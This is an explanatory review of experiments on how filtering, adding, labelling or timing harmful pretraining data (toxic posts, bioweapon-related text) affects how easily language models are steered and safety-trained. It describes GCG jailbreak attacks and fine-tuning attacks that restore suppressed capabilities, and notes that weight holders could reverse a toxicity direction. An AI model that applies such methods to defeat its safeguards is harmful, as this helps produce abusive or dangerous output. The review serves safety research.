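# Does the timing and labelling of harmful data in pretraining affect how controllable a language model is later?

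## The question and how controllability is measured

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It learns to do this from a huge collection of documents, many of them from the web. Some contain insults, advice on making weapons, or stories about machines that turn on their makers. Developers can delete such text, keep it, mark it as harmful, or hold it back until late in training. The question is how each choice affects the controllability of the finished model, meaning how readily a developer can steer it away from harmful output, teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and keep it behaving that way when somebody attacks or retrains it.

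### How a language model is made

Training has three stages. The first and longest is pretraining, which adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, from random starting values until the model is good at predicting the next token in a very large body of text. Midtraining continues this process on a smaller, more selected mix of text, often for the last tenth or so of the run. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has had little or no training as an assistant. Post-training trains it to be an assistant, using example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and an automatic check rewards success. The boundaries between stages are loose, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition.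 O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) call the same stage annealing in *Deep Ignorance*.

The stages differ greatly in size. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of openly documented models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in midtraining. For Olmo 3, another open model family, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining and 45 billion of post-training. Post-training, where most conventional safety work happens, therefore accounts for less than 1% of Olmo 3's training tokens.

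Experiments on pretraining data run at a much smaller scale, because testing a change usually means training again from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report that each run used about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text. The largest K2-Horizon model has more than fifty times as many parameters, and nobody knows how well the small-scale results carry over to larger models.

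Modern pretraining corpora contain hundreds of millions of documents or more, according to O'Brien and colleagues. That is too many for people to read, so developers sort them with word lists and classifiers, which are smaller models that score each document for harm. These tools give conflicting results. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of them, describes an advertisement for cannabis sweets that the pretraining filters let through, two safety classifiers labelled unsafe, and a third labelled controversial. "Harmful data" in any given study therefore means whatever that study's classifier, word list or choice of website picked out.

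### What the experiments vary

The first decision is whether to include harmful text at all. Some experimenters remove it, while others add it in controlled amounts, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* with posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse. Developers can also label the text, either with a control token before each document that marks it as toxic or harmless, or with warning tags at random points inside harmful passages. They can also choose when to introduce the data. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the same set of rewritten harmful text, refusal dialogues and warning tags at the start of pretraining, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%, and trained a further model only on safe text. These decisions are hard to vary one at a time. For instance,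 a model that starts seeing the data later also sees less of it in total unless the experimenter compensates.

Harmful data comes in three kinds, and a finding about one may not hold for another.

Toxic language is abusive or hateful wording. It is common, it comes in endless variants, and producing it takes no expertise.

Dangerous knowledge is information that could help someone cause serious harm, especially with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Researchers usually study a safer proxy for it. O'Brien and colleagues use WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology and reverse genetics. Its questions are closely related to bioweapons knowledge but are not hazardous themselves.

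The remaining kind is text depicting AI systems that misbehave, from science fiction to technical papers about deceptive models. The worry is that a model will imitate these systems. Tice and colleagues define a base model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours it draws on when a prompt casts it in a particular role, such as an AI assistant. They suspect that stories about bad assistants shift that distribution.

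O'Brien and colleagues speculate about why toxic language and dangerous knowledge should be treated separately. They suggest that toxicity and willingness to comply with a harmful request are propensities, which a model can exhibit without any precise information, whereas a laboratory protocol is precise and a model can learn it only from a small set of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. Some training data combines the two categories. For example, the safety scale in Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), *Safety Pretraining*, feeds a single pipeline that covers harassment, malware, fraud and disinformation, so its results don't show the effect on each category separately.

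### Behaviour before and after control

A base model's untouched behaviour is what it writes without intervention, and its controlled behaviour is what it writes after a developer has added a prompt, shifted its internal activity or fine-tuned it. Models can rank differently on the two, and much of the dispute over harmful data depends on which one a critic has in mind. Li and colleagues argue for judging the controlled model because fewer and fewer people use base models unmodified. That is reasonable for a model that stays on a company's servers, but less so for one whose weights anyone can download, since whoever has the weights can choose not to apply the controls.

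Controllability has three parts: how far a method moves behaviour in the intended direction, how much ability the model loses as a result, and how long the change lasts. A large reduction in toxicity is weak evidence of controllability on its own, because a model that starts out very toxic has more room to improve. The relevant comparison is between models' final toxicity levels at the same loss of ability.

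### The measuring instruments

Researchers have usually measured toxic language with Perspective API, a free classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It scores from 0 to 1 how likely a text is to be "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that drives people out of a discussion. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treat the score as a probability and count anything above 0.5 as toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, dispute that the score is a probability. After surveying 241 papers that use or study the tool, they point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on an artificial dataset, half toxic and half clean, that resembles no real corpus. The tool also scores sentences without context and too often flags African-American English and harmless mentions of gay identity.

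Jigsaw retrained the Perspective classifier without versioning it, which makes results from different years harder to compare. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring one standard test set with a later version cut the number of prompts labelled toxic by 49%. They also object to using the same classifier to filter a corpus and to grade the resulting model, because the grade will miss whatever the filter missed. The 4chan experiment partly avoids this problem because its toxic text came from a website, but it still used Perspective to grade the outputs. Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and after that nobody can repeat these measurements exactly.

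The test set, also called RealToxicityPrompts, consists of 100,000 sentence beginnings from web text. Gehman and colleagues had each model write 25 continuations per prompt. They reported the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts that yielded at least one toxic continuation. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that share was 48% even on non-toxic prompts. A low rate of toxicity per continuation can produce such a high share. If every continuation had the same independent 2.6% chance of being toxic, the share would be 1 − (1 − 0.026)^25, or about 48%. Li and colleagues instead sample 3,000 of the prompts and report toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, so their figures should not be compared directly with the older ones.

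ToxiGen is a set of machine-generated toxic and benign statements about 13 demographic groups. It focuses on implicit hostility without swearwords. Researchers use the statements as prompts, to see what a model writes next, and as a classification test, to see whether a model can tell toxic statements from benign ones. Removing toxic text from pretraining can make a model worse at this classification.

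A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a model's internal activations distinguish between two groups of texts. The experimenter feeds the model texts labelled by people or another model, records the activations, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups. Li and colleagues did this with 8,960 ToxiGen statements, training a probe for each attention head (a small component that moves information between positions in the text) on four-fifths of the statements and testing it on the rest. High accuracy means that the distinction is easy to read from the activations, but not necessarily that it guides what the model writes. For example, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that deleting selected weights sharply reduced harmful output while leaving the ability to detect and explain harm largely intact.

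The rise in cross-entropy loss when a model is controlled measures how much worse it becomes at predicting ordinary text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower is better. A loss of 2.60 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens, and 2.88 to about 18. Because the loss is an average, it could hardly change even if the model lost a whole specialist subject, so careful studies add tests such as MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects.

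### The tests of control, and what each misses

The easiest test is to put an instruction or a control token in front of the text and check whether the output changes. Results depend heavily on the test set. When Li and colleagues told a model pretrained only on clean text to be respectful and unbiased, its toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 41.4 to 32.1, but on RealToxicityPrompts it barely changed, from 31.2 to 31.0. The test also assumes a cooperative user, because someone who wants harmful output will leave the token off or, where one exists, supply the token that requests toxic text.

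Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it writes. A probe identifies a direction in the activations that corresponds to toxicity, and the experimenter pushes them the other way. The effect lasts only while someone applies the steering. Li and colleagues steered 30 attention heads at three strengths. At the highest strength, the same clean-data model fell from 41.4 to 19.8 on ToxiGen, but its loss rose from 2.60 to 2.88. Strong enough steering will make almost any model less toxic by damaging its language, so a steering result is of little use without a loss figure.

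To test whether refusal training generalises, developers fine-tune a model to decline certain requests and then try requests that were not in the training set. Sam and colleagues do this with four public collections of harmful requests. They also count refusals of harmless requests, known as over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly. The test tends to miss the effect of rewording. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points to findings that safety behaviour can fail to carry over to prompts with the same meaning but a different structure.

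Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Researchers may use the requests as written or have an algorithm modify them to make compliance more likely. The most common algorithm, GCG, uses the model's own gradients to search for an effective string of tokens to append to the request. Base models need a separate version of the measure because they continue text rather than answer questions, so Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as unfinished passages.

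The measured success rate of an attack depends on the evaluator. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight automatic evaluators identical outputs from two chat models and got attack success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator's labels put the two models close together, at 4.2% and 5.0%. One evaluator rated the first model more than twice as vulnerable as the second, but the gap was not significant after statistical correction. Another rated the second model as more vulnerable, and that gap remained significant. The evaluators disagree partly because some check whether the model complied and others check whether the answer could do any harm. This ambiguity is serious for research on harmful pretraining data, because a model that never saw any virology may comply with a request but produce nonsense. The first criterion counts that response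 as a failure, while the second counts it as a success for data filtering.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons of attack success are between measurements of different things. Sample size also adds uncertainty. Li and colleagues used 200 prompts in their GCG test, and with that many prompts, a measured rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate between about 33% and 47%.

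The last test measures whether safety survives benign fine-tuning (further training on harmless material), and it reveals differences that the other tests miss. Maini and colleagues found that after safety training, attack success was near zero whatever the pretraining data, but they call this similarity misleading. When they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the attack success rate nearly quadrupled for the conventionally pretrained model and barely changed for the safety-pretrained models. One round of fine-tuning on mathematics tests only for accidental loss of safety, whereas a determined adversary would train on harmful text directly. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on harmful text for up to 10,000 steps, and those pretrained on filtered data resisted far longer than those with only post-training safeguards.

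Sam and colleagues ran several tests on one set of models, and the best time to introduce safety data depended on the test, so no single test can substitute for the others.

### Two rival predictions

Both sides start from the same observation: post-training mostly covers over what pretraining has built and seldom removes it. They draw opposite conclusions.

Li and colleagues reason that if a model's mechanisms for toxicity will persist anyway, it is better for them to be easy to find. A network has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so concepts share directions. They expect a concept that is rare in the data to overlap with unrelated, more common ones, so that suppressing it damages those too. More toxic text should give toxicity a more separate direction, which would allow stronger steering with less damage to other concepts. Maini and colleagues reach a related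 view for a different reason. They argue that a model that has never been trained on unsafe material has had no chance to learn how to respond to it.

The opposing prediction, from O'Brien and colleagues, is that an attacker will find it much harder to elicit harmful behaviour from a model that could not learn the relevant knowledge in pretraining. Shallow fine-tuning can hide a capability, and more fine-tuning can quickly restore it, but only if the model had already learned it. The prediction concerns knowledge stored in the weights. Keeping that knowledge out of the model does not protect against a user who pastes the missing information into the prompt.

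These predictions conflict less often than they seem to, because the evidence for the first is mostly about propensities and the evidence for the second is mostly about knowledge. The first prediction also combines two claims that need separate tests. One is that exposure helps by itself, and the 4chan posts, which were unlabelled, are relevant to this claim. The other is that exposure helps when a tag, a rewritten context or a refusal also indicates what the material is. A developer could accept this other claim and still filter every unlabelled insult out of the corpus.

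## Experiments that change how much toxic language a model sees

The most direct test of whether exposure to toxic language makes a model easier to control is to vary only the amount of it in pretraining. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers mostly removed toxic text. Li and colleagues later added more, and most of the evidence that unlabelled exposure helps comes from their experiment.

### Removing toxic text

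Gehman and colleagues continued pretraining the finished GPT-2 on non-toxic web documents. The share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. When they used toxic documents instead, the share rose to 77%. Banning a list of swearwords only reduced it from 48% to 43%. Only PPLM, an early form of activation steering, did better than the extra pretraining, at 17%. PPLM uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's activations during generation, and it took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

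In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large scrape of English web pages, after deleting every document whose Perspective toxicity score exceeded a threshold. Their mildest filter kept 85% of the documents and cut the share of non-toxic prompts for which the model produced a toxic continuation from 44% to 28%. It barely affected the model's loss on the cleanest documents.

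The strictest filter brought the share down to 17%, but it kept only 22% of the documents. The resulting model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. A filter that strict also removes a lot of harmless text, so these losses are weak evidence that toxic text in particular is valuable.

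Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate the outputs. After strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored as very likely toxic to be non-toxic. Among the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Filtering also made the model worse at predicting text about women than text about men, and it reduced performance more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English.

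Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same harm with methods that developers apply after pretraining. One of these, PPLM, multiplied perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so higher is worse) by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to the labelled data that all these methods use, because annotators too often mark minority dialects and identity words as toxic. A developer who keeps the toxic text and steers the model away from it later also needs labelled examples, and so can inherit the same bias.

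Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, made the most systematic comparison of filters. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered at five Perspective thresholds, and on one version with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents. They measured how much toxic text each model produced, and also fine-tuned each model to identify toxic text and to answer questions. The table gives the change relative to a model trained on all of C4.

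| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

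Stricter filters reduced toxic output but also made identification worse. Removing everything above the 0.5 threshold cut toxic generation by a third and reduced identification performance by less than 2%. The larger drop in identification at the strictest threshold came mostly from DynaHate, a collection of adversarial hate-speech examples. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on DynaHate's hardest round, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen.

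The small differences may be noise, because Longpre and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per setting. They list results for unfiltered C4 twice, with a score of 91.2 in one place and 93.1 in the other on one identification test. That 1.9-point gap is about as large as the inverse filter's gain on the same test.

The filters also removed a good deal of long, well-edited prose. Longpre and colleagues found that the documents Perspective flagged in C4 were 2.5 times as long as the rest and scored higher on a standard measure of text quality. In the Pile, a corpus with labelled sources, books were the most toxic category and among the best written. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) later proposed rewriting toxic passages before training to avoid such losses. It reported much lower toxicity but slightly worse text, and noted that rewriting can weaken sarcasm and emotional intensity,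 among other things.

Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should keep toxic text in the pretraining data, so that the model learns to recognise it, and curb toxic output afterwards. Their experiments supported keeping the text, but they did not test ways to curb their models' output.

### Adding 4chan posts to a clean corpus

In a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Li and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus a varying amount of text from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, which increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. At each step they trained two models with different random seeds. Holding C4 constant was an improvement on the filtering studies because no model lost any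 clean text.

Without intervention, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan data rose from 0% to 20%. Li and colleagues then applied several methods of control, mainly inference-time intervention, a kind of activation steering.

The method starts with a linear probe for each attention head, of which OLMo-1B has 384 (16 in each of 24 layers). The experimenter picks the 30 heads whose probes best separate toxic from benign statements, and leaves the others alone, since pushing a head that carries little information about toxicity would damage the text for no benefit. Each chosen head gets a direction that points from benign activations towards toxic ones. While the model writes, the method shifts the head's activation the opposite way:

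new activation = old activation − α × toxicity direction

The multiplier α sets the strength, and Li and colleagues used 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong).

Steering reversed the order of the models. Up to a 4chan share of 10%, more toxic training data meant less toxic steered output on ToxiGen. These are the results for the clean model and the 10% model, with toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100:

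| Training data | Control | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
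| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

At each steering strength, the 10% model is less toxic than the clean model on both tests. This comparison overstates its advantage, because medium and strong steering also damage it more. Strong steering raises its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which is equivalent to going from choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 25. The clean model's loss reaches only 2.88 at the same setting. The very low toxicity scores in the last row therefore come from a model whose language has deteriorated badly, and no setting of the clean model is comparable.

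A fairer comparison holds the loss roughly equal. The 10% model has a loss of 2.85 with medium steering, and the clean model has a loss of 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 10% model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33). With gentler steering, the 10% model has a loss of 2.65 and scores 16.25 on ToxiGen and 20.09 on RealToxicityPrompts. Linear interpolation between the clean model's weak and medium settings gives about 34.5 and 23.9 at the same loss, so the 10% model's advantage is very large on ToxiGen and modest on RealToxicityPrompts.

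One likely reason for the split is that Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen statements. If they took the steering directions from the same probes, as their description suggests, ToxiGen tests the method on the kind of text used to fit it, and RealToxicityPrompts is the more independent test. They also chose the 10% dose because it gave the lowest toxicity after steering on ToxiGen, which biases the ToxiGen comparison slightly further towards that dose.

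### Prompting and fine-tuning the same models

The prompting result is less dramatic but easier to interpret, because both models have the same loss of 2.62. Without an instruction, the 10% model scores 8 points higher than the clean model on ToxiGen and 15 points higher on RealToxicityPrompts. When both are instructed to be respectful and avoid toxic content, it scores 3 and 6 points lower. The instruction therefore had a much larger effect on the model trained on 4chan data, on both tests.

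Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, gave the 10% model only a small advantage. It scored 37.62 on ToxiGen and 25.78 on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 39.27 and 28.00 for the clean model. The 10% model's loss was slightly higher, at 2.71 compared with 2.68.

The gap was much wider after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The clean model scored 38.86 and 29.67 on the two tests, and the 10% model scored 27.45 and 13.02. Their losses were 2.71 and 2.73 respectively. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that toxic data makes a model easier to control, because the advantage appears on both tests, comes with almost no increase in loss, and does not depend on the probes.

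It is also a little odd that DPO detoxified the 4chan model so thoroughly. DPO barely changed the clean model, which had scored 41.40 and 31.15 before any treatment, and the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a general collection that does not target toxicity. Perhaps the 4chan model had learned toxicity as a distinct concept, as Li and colleagues believe, with some support from their probes. But perhaps it had learned 4chan's style as a separate way of writing, and training on polished answers moved it out of that style, removing the toxicity along with the slang.

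Adding more toxic data helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity on ToxiGen rose again once the 4chan share passed 10%, although it stayed below the clean model's level. After DPO, the 15% model did about as well as the 10% model, and the 20% model did worse, at 29.34 and 15.97. Li and colleagues do not explain the reversal, and they advise developers to find the best amount by experiment. They regard 25% as far too much for a real training run and included it only to make sure the range they tested contained the best amount.

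### The jailbreak test

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with the suffix-searching algorithm GCG. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of prompts against the clean model and 82% against the 10% model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%, respectively. From these results, Li and colleagues suggest that toxic pretraining can make a model more resistant to attack.

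Steering clearly helped both models. The difference between them is much less certain. With 200 prompts, the rates correspond to 92 successes against 77. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200 + 0.385 × 0.615 / 200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The gap of 7.5 points therefore has a 95% interval from about −2 to +17. Two equally vulnerable models would differ by at least this much about one time in eight. If both models faced the same prompts, a paired analysis might narrow the interval, but it would need the result for each prompt. Detecting a true difference of this size four times out of five would take roughly 680 prompts per model.

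The jailbreak result also has a problem that more prompts would not solve. After strong steering, the 10% model had a loss of 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. A model that writes worse may fail to produce a harmful answer simply because it struggles to write anything coherent. The jailbreak result should therefore carry very little weight.

### How far the 4chan result reaches

The basic effect looks real for these models, but Li and colleagues go too far in calling their finding "a definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic data.

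The models that saw 4chan also trained for longer. A 10% share adds about 2 billion tokens, and the 25% run was 28% longer than the clean one. Li and colleagues compared models after equal numbers of tokens on the MMLU knowledge test, where accuracy stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%, but they did not do the same for steering. A tenth more text seems unlikely to halve steered toxicity by itself, but it could explain some of the smaller differences, such as the one after supervised fine-tuning.

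The choice of 4chan is a bigger worry. Its posts differ from most of C4 in slang, topics and rhythm, so a model could distinguish them from other text without learning much about toxicity in general. The experiment lacks a control in which models are trained on C4 plus the same amount of harmless text from an equally distinctive forum. If toxicity also became easier to remove from those models, the benefit would come from something other than toxic content. A second useful control would spread the toxic text across news comments, novels and ordinary web pages, where style is a poor guide to toxicity.

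Perspective scored all the continuations. It is best at catching open abuse, so a steered model that replaced slurs with polite contempt might score as less toxic than it was. The average loss could also stay low even if steering had badly damaged the model's handling of African-American English or of sentences about gay people. Xu and colleagues found this kind of uneven damage with an earlier steering method.

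All of these results come from one model size and about 20 billion tokens of clean text, less than a seven-hundredth of what the largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on. It is hard to guess whether larger models would benefit more or less from extra toxic data. They have more internal dimensions, so concepts might not need to share directions as much, which would reduce the benefit. But they also represent more concepts, which could increase the sharing.

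The "clean" model's training data also contained some toxic text. Welbl and colleagues estimate that about 0.6% of documents in C4 are toxic, and cite a figure of 4.3% for GPT-2's training data. Developers usually have to decide whether to delete a few per cent of an ordinary web crawl. Li and colleagues tested 0%, 5% and more of added 4chan, so their experiment provides little evidence about the difference between leaving C4 as it is and filtering it further.

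Welbl and colleagues tested that difference, though they were not looking for an effect on steerability. They applied PPLM to both the model trained on ordinary C4 and the one trained on the most strictly filtered version. The filtered model was about as easy to steer and ended up much less toxic. On non-toxic prompts, steering reduced the share with a toxic continuation from 44% to 25% for the ordinary model (a relative reduction of 43%) and from 17% to 9% for the filtered one (47%). On toxic prompts, the reductions were small for both, from 87% to 76% and from 41% to 37%.

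This result is evidence against any general rule that filtering makes toxicity harder to control, but it does not refute Li and colleagues. PPLM is a different method, Welbl and colleagues did not compare the models at equal loss, and the filtered model was already a worse language model before steering. The two results could both be true if toxic text makes toxicity easier to control only when it makes up several per cent of the data.

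### Keeping toxic text but penalising its imitation

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) leaves toxic text in the corpus and trains the model not to predict it, which gives developers an alternative to deleting the text or letting the model imitate it.

Their method starts with influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if a training example counted slightly more. They use these to score each training token by how much it promotes toxic continuations compared with harmless ones. Tokens in the top 1% are candidates. The method then favours documents with many high-scoring tokens, adds the immediate neighbours of each chosen token, and stops when it has flagged 2% of the corpus. Training minimises

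loss = −Σ log p(ordinary token) + λ Σ log p(flagged token)

with λ set to 1. The first sum is the usual objective and rewards the model for predicting ordinary text. The second has the opposite sign, so the model does better by making the flagged tokens improbable. It still reads them as context for what follows.

Coalson and colleagues trained several small models from scratch on four passes through a billion tokens of web text. For Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations averaged 0.585 after ordinary training. Deleting toxic documents lowered this average to 0.375, applying DPO to the ordinary model lowered it to 0.437, and the penalty lowered it to 0.118. Adding DPO after the penalty lowered it slightly further, to 0.097.

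The penalty raised perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2 and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA from 50.9% to 46.4%. Deleting toxic documents left perplexity at 18.6 and accuracy at 49.1%. Coalson and colleagues had replaced the deleted documents with clean ones, so their filtered model trained on as much text as the others. This suggests that much of the damage Welbl and colleagues saw from strict filtering came from the loss of data.

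The size of the penalty's advantage depends on which classifier scores the outputs. Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify both to choose the toxic examples that guided the penalty and to score the outputs. The examples and the test prompts also came from the same dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, though from separate parts of it. When they rescored the outputs with a classifier for implicit toxicity, the penalty reduced the average score from 0.548 to 0.245, a little more than a factor of two, compared with a factor of five under Detoxify. Filtering reached 0.404, so the penalty still did better.

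The penalised model also resisted attack better. In a GCG test on 100 prompts with the smaller Pythia-410M, the attack produced toxic text 22% of the time with the penalised model, compared with 39% to 43% for the ordinary and DPO-trained models. The gap between 22% and 39% is 17 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 30. This is firmer evidence than the jailbreak result for 4chan data, although it concerns toxic wording rather than dangerous instructions.

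Applying the penalty late raised perplexity less than applying it from the start. Coalson and colleagues further trained models that had finished ordinary pretraining, using the penalty on up to 800 million tokens. Toxicity scores fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.7, and perplexity rose by at most 6.5%, compared with 19% for Pythia-1B when the penalty applied from the start. The models they trained from scratch used relatively little data, which may have made the early penalty's effect on perplexity look larger than it would be in a full-sized run.

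These results support the claim that toxic text can stay in the corpus without making the model toxic if training also indicates what the model should do with it. This is a narrower claim than the one Li and colleagues make. Tice and colleagues see something similar with texts about AI. Their helpful documents often show an AI system considering a misaligned action and then choosing the aligned one.

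One experiment by Coalson and colleagues makes it hard to accept their claim that their models never learn toxic representations. They found the direction in Pythia-1B's final layer that separates toxic from non-toxic prompts, and added varying amounts of it while the model wrote. In the ordinary model, toxicity rose from 0.47 at the most negative setting to 0.69 at the most positive. In the penalised model, positive amounts had no effect, but negative amounts raised toxicity to 1.0. The penalised model had evidently learned which words to avoid, and reversing the direction made it produce them. Its text may have been barely coherent at that point, as the paper does not report its fluency. Still, anyone who can download the weights could look for the same direction and use it to make the penalised model more toxic than the ordinary one.

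## Experiments that remove a subject of knowledge

Filtering out toxic text mostly changes how often a model is abusive, but filtering out a subject such as virology may remove an ability, because a model is unlikely to work out thousands of specific facts it never read.

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered to remove harmful content in general, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Their own models, trained on data filtered to remove material on biological threats, resisted fine-tuning for much longer.

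### Filtering out text on biological threats

The filter began with a list of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on biological threats. About 92% of pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training set. The "strong" filter deleted the rest, 8.4% of pretraining documents, along with 9.4% of midtraining documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which cleared about half of them. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

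O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered, losing a good deal of harmless biology text to avoid letting hazardous text through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. On WMDP-Bio, a test of bioweapons-related knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance when they scored the text of each answer without seeing lettered options. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge. On the ordinary multiple-choice version of the test, circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when they resemble the target knowledge, worked slightly better than filtering.

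Filtering withstood further training better than post-training safeguards did. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents themselves, the filtered models resisted this training for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged, because those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

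O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run many more. The researchers suspect that finding good data would be harder for an attacker, and point out that the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific abstracts on biological threats and tested models on them with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool therefore still needs a way to decline harmful requests. The models had not been trained as assistants, so the experiment doesn't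 show whether ignorance of a subject makes refusal harder to teach.

### Filtering documents or single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested refusal. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons, because small models contain too little knowledge of weapons for a test to detect its loss. The neighbouring subject they tried to preserve was biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

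Filtering whole documents fits this material badly. The document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Meanwhile, most pages contained at least a few medical tokens, and only 23% had none. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained a classifier that judges each token in context, and they used it in two ways:

- With loss masking, the model reads medical tokens as context but receives no training in predicting them.
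- With token removal, a placeholder also takes the place of each medical token, so the model never reads the original.

In tests on models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens did as much damage to medical knowledge as filtering documents, and less to biology.

The most quoted result is a measure of how far the filtered models fell behind:

slowdown = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered)

Here C(filtered) is the computing power used to train the filtered model, and C(unfiltered) is the computing power an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

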